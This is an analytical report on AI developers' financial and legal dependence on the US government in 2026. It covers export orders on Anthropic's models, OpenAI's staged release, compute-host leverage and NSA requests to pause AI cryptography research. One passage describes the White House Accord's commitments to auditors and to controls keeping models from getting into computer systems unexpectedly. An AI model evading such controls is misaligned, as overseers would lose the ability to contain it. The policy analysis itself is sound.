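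Anthropic has described its exposure differently to customers and in court. The day after the supply chain designation arrived, Amodei (2026) assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. Days later, Anthropic's lawyers told a judge that the government's measures could cost the company billions of dollars. The claims are compatible because Amodei was describing the designation's legal scope, while the lawyers included Hegseth's ban and the reactions of nervous customers. But each claim suited Anthropic's purpose, and neither reliably shows how much the company depends on Washington.

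A prospectus is somewhat better evidence, because the company is liable for misleading investors, though it has reason to list every conceivable danger. Anthropic warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the federal ban and the designation, and that measures like the June export controls could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a more specific warning that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection however the litigation ends. Risks take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, so the length of the warnings is little evidence of how likely the company thinks those events are.

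Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a summary of its IPO filing by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. Google, Microsoft and Meta each earn a larger share abroad, but most of Google's and Meta's foreign income comes from advertising, which an export control on AI models would not affect. Nearly all of Anthropic's foreign revenue comes from access to its models.

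If foreign customers still accounted for a third of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, they paid it about $5.7 billion, or $62 million a day. At that rate, an 18-day export control like the June order, but covering all its models, would cost the company about $1.1 billion in foreign sales alone.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion. The Pentagon's $200 million award would have provided 1.5% of that if the Pentagon had spent it all that year, but it initially committed a sum equal to about 0.015% of revenue. The value of the classified agreement signed in February 2026 is unknown, but military sales would have to grow many times over to become a significant share of revenue.

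OpenAI has not published how much it earns abroad. Altman has called India its second-largest market by users, though users in poorer countries bring in less money each. Like Anthropic, OpenAI sells access to models, so an export control would affect whatever foreign revenue it has.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Capefearadvisors reported that close to half of its spending went to Microsoft, including about 81% of its cost of revenue (the direct cost of serving customers). That implies OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $16 billion, more than it received from all its own customers. OpenAI has since spread its computing across more suppliers, including Oracle and Amazon, so Microsoft's share has probably fallen. But OpenAI would still have to find another host for a great deal of work if Microsoft stopped hosting it.

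### Pressing the host instead

Anthropic had committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing when it amended its prospectus in early November 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its main suppliers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and each has more federal business than Anthropic does.

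Having several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection, because an official would have to press several hosts at once to stop its work. The investor blog inter.capital counted three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, in the agreements public by mid-2026. However, moving a training run from one kind of chip to another takes engineering time, so losing one host could still delay a model.

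SpaceX is probably the computing host through which Washington could most easily put pressure on Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through 2029. According to inter.capital, either company can leave the deal on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX would not need a legal excuse to drop Anthropic. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic and depends more on federal money than the other hosts do.

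But SpaceX has a financial reason to keep Anthropic's business. Anthropic pays it $15 billion a year, about four times what federal agencies paid SpaceX in 2025 and equal to 80% of SpaceX's total revenue that year. SpaceX would not give that up to protect an AI contract worth $100 million a year. It might do so to protect its launch and spectrum licenses, which $15.4 billion of its revenue depends on, if officials were willing to threaten them.

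The same comparison suggests that Amazon would resist. In the second quarter of 2026 it recorded a $50.5 billion increase in the value of its Anthropic stock, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which cites Amazon's quarterly report. That paper gain is about as much as Amazon plans to invest in data centers for government agencies. Amazon also earns money from renting chips to Anthropic and from its cloud customers' use of Claude.

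Microsoft has a similar reason to protect OpenAI. Payments of $16 billion from OpenAI would be close to 6% of Microsoft's annual revenue, and probably several times what it earns from federal agencies. OpenAI's accounts cover the calendar year and Microsoft's year ends in June, but the gap between OpenAI's payments and federal revenue is too large for that to matter.

These comparisons leave out a milder form of pressure, in which a host keeps its contracts but puts a developer at the back of the line for new capacity. This would cost the host almost nothing because other customers are waiting. Anthropic buys some computing at short notice, but this is expensive. It spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, according to Rijo, equal to 29% of its revenue, and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. A developer that lost a host's goodwill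 might have to buy much more this way.

Cloud hosts also sell the models, and Eastmoney reported that about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google. If officials persuaded these partners to stop offering Claude, some customers would sign up with Anthropic directly, but others buy through their cloud provider because they have already committed to spending money there. Google is in a stronger position than Anthropic on all these points because it owns its data centers, designs its own chips and sells its models through its own cloud.

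### Investors and share sales

Washington could also try to influence a developer through its shareholders, but this would be difficult at Anthropic. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for Anthropic's share sale, a company controlled by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of the board. The filing also shows that strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Amazon could sell its shares under government pressure, but it could not use them to change Anthropic's policy.

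A developer also depends on Washington to go public, because it cannot sell shares until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has reviewed its registration statement and the statement has taken effect. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026, published its filing on October 26 and began trading in November. There is no public evidence that the SEC delayed the offering for political reasons. But the export order came less than two weeks after Anthropic submitted the draft, and Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, called the government's ability to shut the company down a problem for the offering.

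Investors had read the warnings about Washington and evidently thought the risk was tolerable. On November 17 Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At the top price, the sale would have raised $64.4 billion, or $74.0 billion if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them. It raised $81.3 billion, more than either figure and the largest amount ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

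Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A government action that frightened investors would lower the share price and the value of employees' stock, but the company could go without new money for some time. The cash and the sale proceeds would cover less than a quarter of its computing commitments, so it still needs its revenue to keep growing.

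SpaceX raised $75 billion in a share offering in June, and Google and Meta can pay for most of their AI spending from advertising. OpenAI has less protection because its losses are so large. It said in June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus and that an offering might "be a while". Until that offering closes, an investigation or an export order could cost OpenAI more by scaring off investors than by stopping sales to customers.

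## What companies did when pressed

A company's dependence on the US government does not determine how it responds to a demand. Anthropic earned very little from the Pentagon and refused its contract terms in February 2026, but in June it obeyed a Commerce Department letter within hours. OpenAI limited the release of a model without receiving any order. Both companies appear to have paused some research at an intelligence agency's request.

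### Why Anthropic refused in February and obeyed in June

The Pentagon and the Commerce Department wanted very different things, and the law gave Anthropic much more freedom to refuse the Pentagon.

| | Pentagon's contract terms (February) | Commerce Department's letter (June) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What officials wanted | Permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes | A license before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
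| Time to decide | Three days | None |
| What obeying would cost | Two restrictions the company considered essential, with no end date | Sales of two models, "until further notice" |
| What refusing would mean | Declining a sale, which is legal | Possible criminal charges, with up to 20 years in prison |
| Grounds for a lawsuit | The ordinary ones, at least in the California court | Only constitutional claims or a plain excess of authority |

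Accepting the Pentagon's terms would have required Anthropic to give up limits that had always been part of its usage policy for the military. Withdrawing a model conflicted less with the company's beliefs. As HSF Kramer noted, Amodei had called for more regulation to keep unsafe models from the public in an open letter earlier in June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The company obeyed the directive, but objected that officials had not followed a process "grounded in technical facts" and that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

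Both punishments came quickly, but the February one did its damage more slowly. Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of the president's post, but most of the threatened loss would come from other customers, who would take weeks or months to leave. So Anthropic could take ten days to file a lawsuit and keep selling in the meantime. In June, by contrast, any answer Fable 5 gave after the letter arrived could have counted as an unlicensed export.

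Anthropic let the officials' 90-minute deadline pass and withdrew the models only after the letter arrived. According to Anthropic, the letter did not give specific details of the security concern, so it added little technical evidence, but it did impose a license requirement backed by criminal penalties. This sequence suggests that the law mattered more to Anthropic than the danger officials described.

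This comparison is imperfect because the two sides disagree about what Anthropic's executives said that afternoon, and the executives may simply have needed a few hours to decide. They also had a new reason to avoid a long fight, since the company had submitted a draft prospectus eleven days earlier.

HSF Kramer concluded that negotiating over export controls may work better than suing. Both approaches took Anthropic about the same time, but it won its injunction in California without conceding anything, while the export controls ended only after it made promises about future models. However, Anthropic would probably have had a much weaker case against the June letter than it had in March.

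### Cooperation without an order

In early May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, coordinates the arrangement.

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order inviting other developers to do something similar, with up to 30 days for the review. The law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that he expressly disclaimed any authority to require licenses or advance approval for AI models. But he also set up procedures that could outlast a purely informal arrangement. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), highlighted the classified benchmarks to be run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications. Officials also had to decide which models were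 capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

OpenAI was reviewed before officials had finished writing the rules. In late June two White House offices asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had discussed the model with Altman the day before the news broke, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

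The preview began on June 26 with 20 partners. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. However, OpenAI wrote in its announcement that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and the people who defend computer networks. The company said it was cooperating because this was "the strongest path to broader availability".

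CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model broadly two days later (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

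The official was right about the law, because the June order created no power to approve or refuse a release. But OpenAI had said publicly that it would have preferred to release the model differently, and two weeks earlier officials had shown what they could do to a model they considered unsafe. The threat may not be the whole explanation, because the source said OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

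OpenAI's broad release came 13 days after the preview began, so cooperating saved it only five days compared with the 18 that Anthropic lost. Cooperating was still much less disruptive, because OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product from existing users and could sell to its 20 partners while it waited. But if officials had kept asking for more tests, OpenAI would have had no order to challenge.

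### Who chooses the first customers

On July 17, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This affected Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive security work, and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI program. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarized the report as saying that both programs' partner lists now needed government approval. According to Quartz (2026), a new program called Gold Eagle would give one central body authority to choose the partners.

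The White House again called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The change was less abrupt than it sounded, because officials had approved a list of Mythos users before June. A company could probably add a partner without permission and break no law. Anthropic did the same when it added about 50 organizations to that earlier list, including one that worried officials.

Companies agreed to a finished version of the review framework at a White House meeting on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, according to Fortune (2026). The administration did not publish the framework, and only participating companies can see its details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers or which "trusted partners" get early access. A small developer that was not invited cannot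 tell whether its next model will need a review. Outsiders also cannot compare what officials asked of each company, and that comparison would be the most useful evidence in a retaliation case.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process in June "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). He also said it had produced an almost complete moratorium on new releases. The moratorium claim was too strong, at least as a description of a lasting effect, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had their models on general sale within two weeks, but his complaint about opacity has held up better.

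### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The companies accepted their first deadlines on December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. Reuters reported the details in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

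- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It must also announce how it will introduce controls that keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. An independent committee of its board should also meet by then to review compliance, though the companies promised only to "aim" for this.

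A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

The Accord is weak evidence that pressure works, because the companies had other reasons to sign. Anthropic had already arranged for several outside organizations to test Fable 5 before releasing it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need for public confidence in the technology. Meta has almost no federal business to protect, so fear of losing contracts cannot explain its signature. The magazine also reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding, which gives the companies a reason to show that voluntary promises are enough.

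The deadlines make it harder for the companies to back out. In September a company could have interpreted the promises however it liked, but after December 31 officials and reporters can ask each of the six for the name of its auditor.

### The request to pause cryptography research

During the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

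The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The New York Times broke the story on December 3, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings and were limiting their models' ability to find new weaknesses. They did not announce a pause and argued that delaying legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

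The companies seem to have gone further in private. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a December 6 Reuters story, reports that Anthropic had shelved the work in October, Google had effectively stopped in November, and OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether every company had complied, but the Reuters account is more specific. If it is right, the companies did what the NSA asked and used their public statement to argue against doing it for long.

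Nobody quoted in these accounts cited a law that required the pause. The companies had brought the findings to the government themselves, so they may have agreed because they shared the NSA's worry. The research also earned them little or no revenue. Anthropic cooperated even though the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which was excluding the company from its supply chain at the time. Anthropic's refusal in February evidently did not reflect a general unwillingness to work with the military.

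A longer pause would be harder to accept. 杨 reported one source's estimate that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. A two-month pause would use about two-thirds of that lead. However, the estimate concerned models in general, and the lead in cryptography may differ. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argued that American restrictions would not protect national security because nobody can monopolize mathematical discoveries.

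The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit what commercial users can do in the field, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Companies would submit major code-breaking discoveries to the agency for review, though Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them. Foreign researchers have the most to lose, since the government might classify a result one of them found and then bar that person from reading it.

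VandeHei added that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". That claim is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement in July that companies need no permission. VandeHei did not name the models or explain how officials stopped them, and he may have been counting Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. If there were others, the public cases are a small sample of what companies have agreed to.

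### What the government could not do without

The government's need for AI has limited how hard it can press companies. In the post calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, Hegseth wrote that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, until the military could move to "a better and more patriotic service". The war with Iran began the next day, when Claude was still the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

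This dependence delayed the punishment but did not prevent it, and the war even helped the government before the appeals court in Washington.

Anthropic's Mythos model did more to change officials' behavior. On April 7, less than five weeks after the designation, the company announced it would offer Mythos for defensive security work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it put substantial resources into securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17. According to news reports the court cited, the White House budget office was preparing procedures for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA, which had cut off at least some access to Claude in the days after Trump's post, began deploying the new model.

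Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that the White House had considered an executive order to weed out Anthropic. By early May, the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the Pentagon's designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials had a practical reason to change course, because an agency that refuses to use a tool like Mythos leaves the vulnerabilities it could detect for someone else to find. HSF Kramer cited a news report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems.

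Mythos's hacking abilities gave Anthropic only limited protection. The Pentagon kept its designation of Anthropic in force, and in June the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of the same abilities that had made Mythos attractive. Anthropic's bargaining advantage was also temporary, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities by early May, according to Axios, which gave officials another supplier.

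### Do companies settle or stay away?

The record of 2026 mostly supports the argument that these tools work because companies settle early. Anthropic negotiated over the June letter instead of suing, OpenAI accepted a staged release, and three developers reportedly paused research on request. Early settlements are easier to keep private than refusals, so the public record probably understates how often companies give in.

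Companies usually made only limited concessions, such as a delay of a few weeks, access for testers, or a pause in research that few customers would notice. When the Pentagon asked for a lasting change in what a model could be used for, Anthropic refused, while OpenAI and Google accepted "lawful" use with weaker limits. In a memorandum to employees, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", according to a news article in the court record. How well pressure works for a demand like the Pentagon's seems to depend on whether the company has already made refusing part of its identity.

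Critics of the government's approach expect it to drive companies away from government work. Trade associations told the court in California that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. But the same associations described members redesigning their products to avoid Anthropic's technology so that they could keep their Pentagon contracts. Two months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, eight companies agreed to put their technology on its classified networks. Anthropic is still in court seeking the right to compete for Pentagon work.

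Avoiding federal contracts would not have protected a developer from much of this pressure. The June letter covered models that Anthropic sold commercially, and the NSA asked companies to stop research that no contract required them to do.

The lesson may be different for smaller companies and foreign customers, but it is harder to observe. A start-up that decides never to bid on a defense contract leaves no public record of its reasons. HSF Kramer asked whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI tools that can disappear overnight. If many decide not to, American developers will lose revenue because of a dispute they took no part in.

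Some companies have responded by asking for more formal regulation. Paul Lekas, head of public policy at a trade group representing some leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process" and that the industry wanted to avoid one-off licenses, according to PYMNTS. Published rules would limit officials as well as companies, and a company that had followed them could cite its compliance in court.

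### Demands to loosen and to tighten

Officials have used such pressure both to remove a developer's restrictions and to demand stronger safeguards. Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February because Claude came with too many limits, and Lutnick restricted Fable 5 in June because its safeguards seemed too weak. Under Secretary Michael, who had negotiated for fewer limits on the Pentagon's behalf, later cited the June export controls as an example of how to treat uncooperative labs.

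The two demands are compatible. HSF Kramer described a government that wants "unfettered access" to AI for its own use while restricting what others can get, especially abroad. A developer could satisfy both demands by training a permissive model for the military and a more cautious one for the public. But anyone who welcomes the pressure when it strengthens safeguards has to accept that the same officials can use it to remove them, often with just a phone call.

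Accepting the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" language in February did not protect OpenAI from other government demands. Four months later, the administration was approving GPT-5.6's first customers one at a time.
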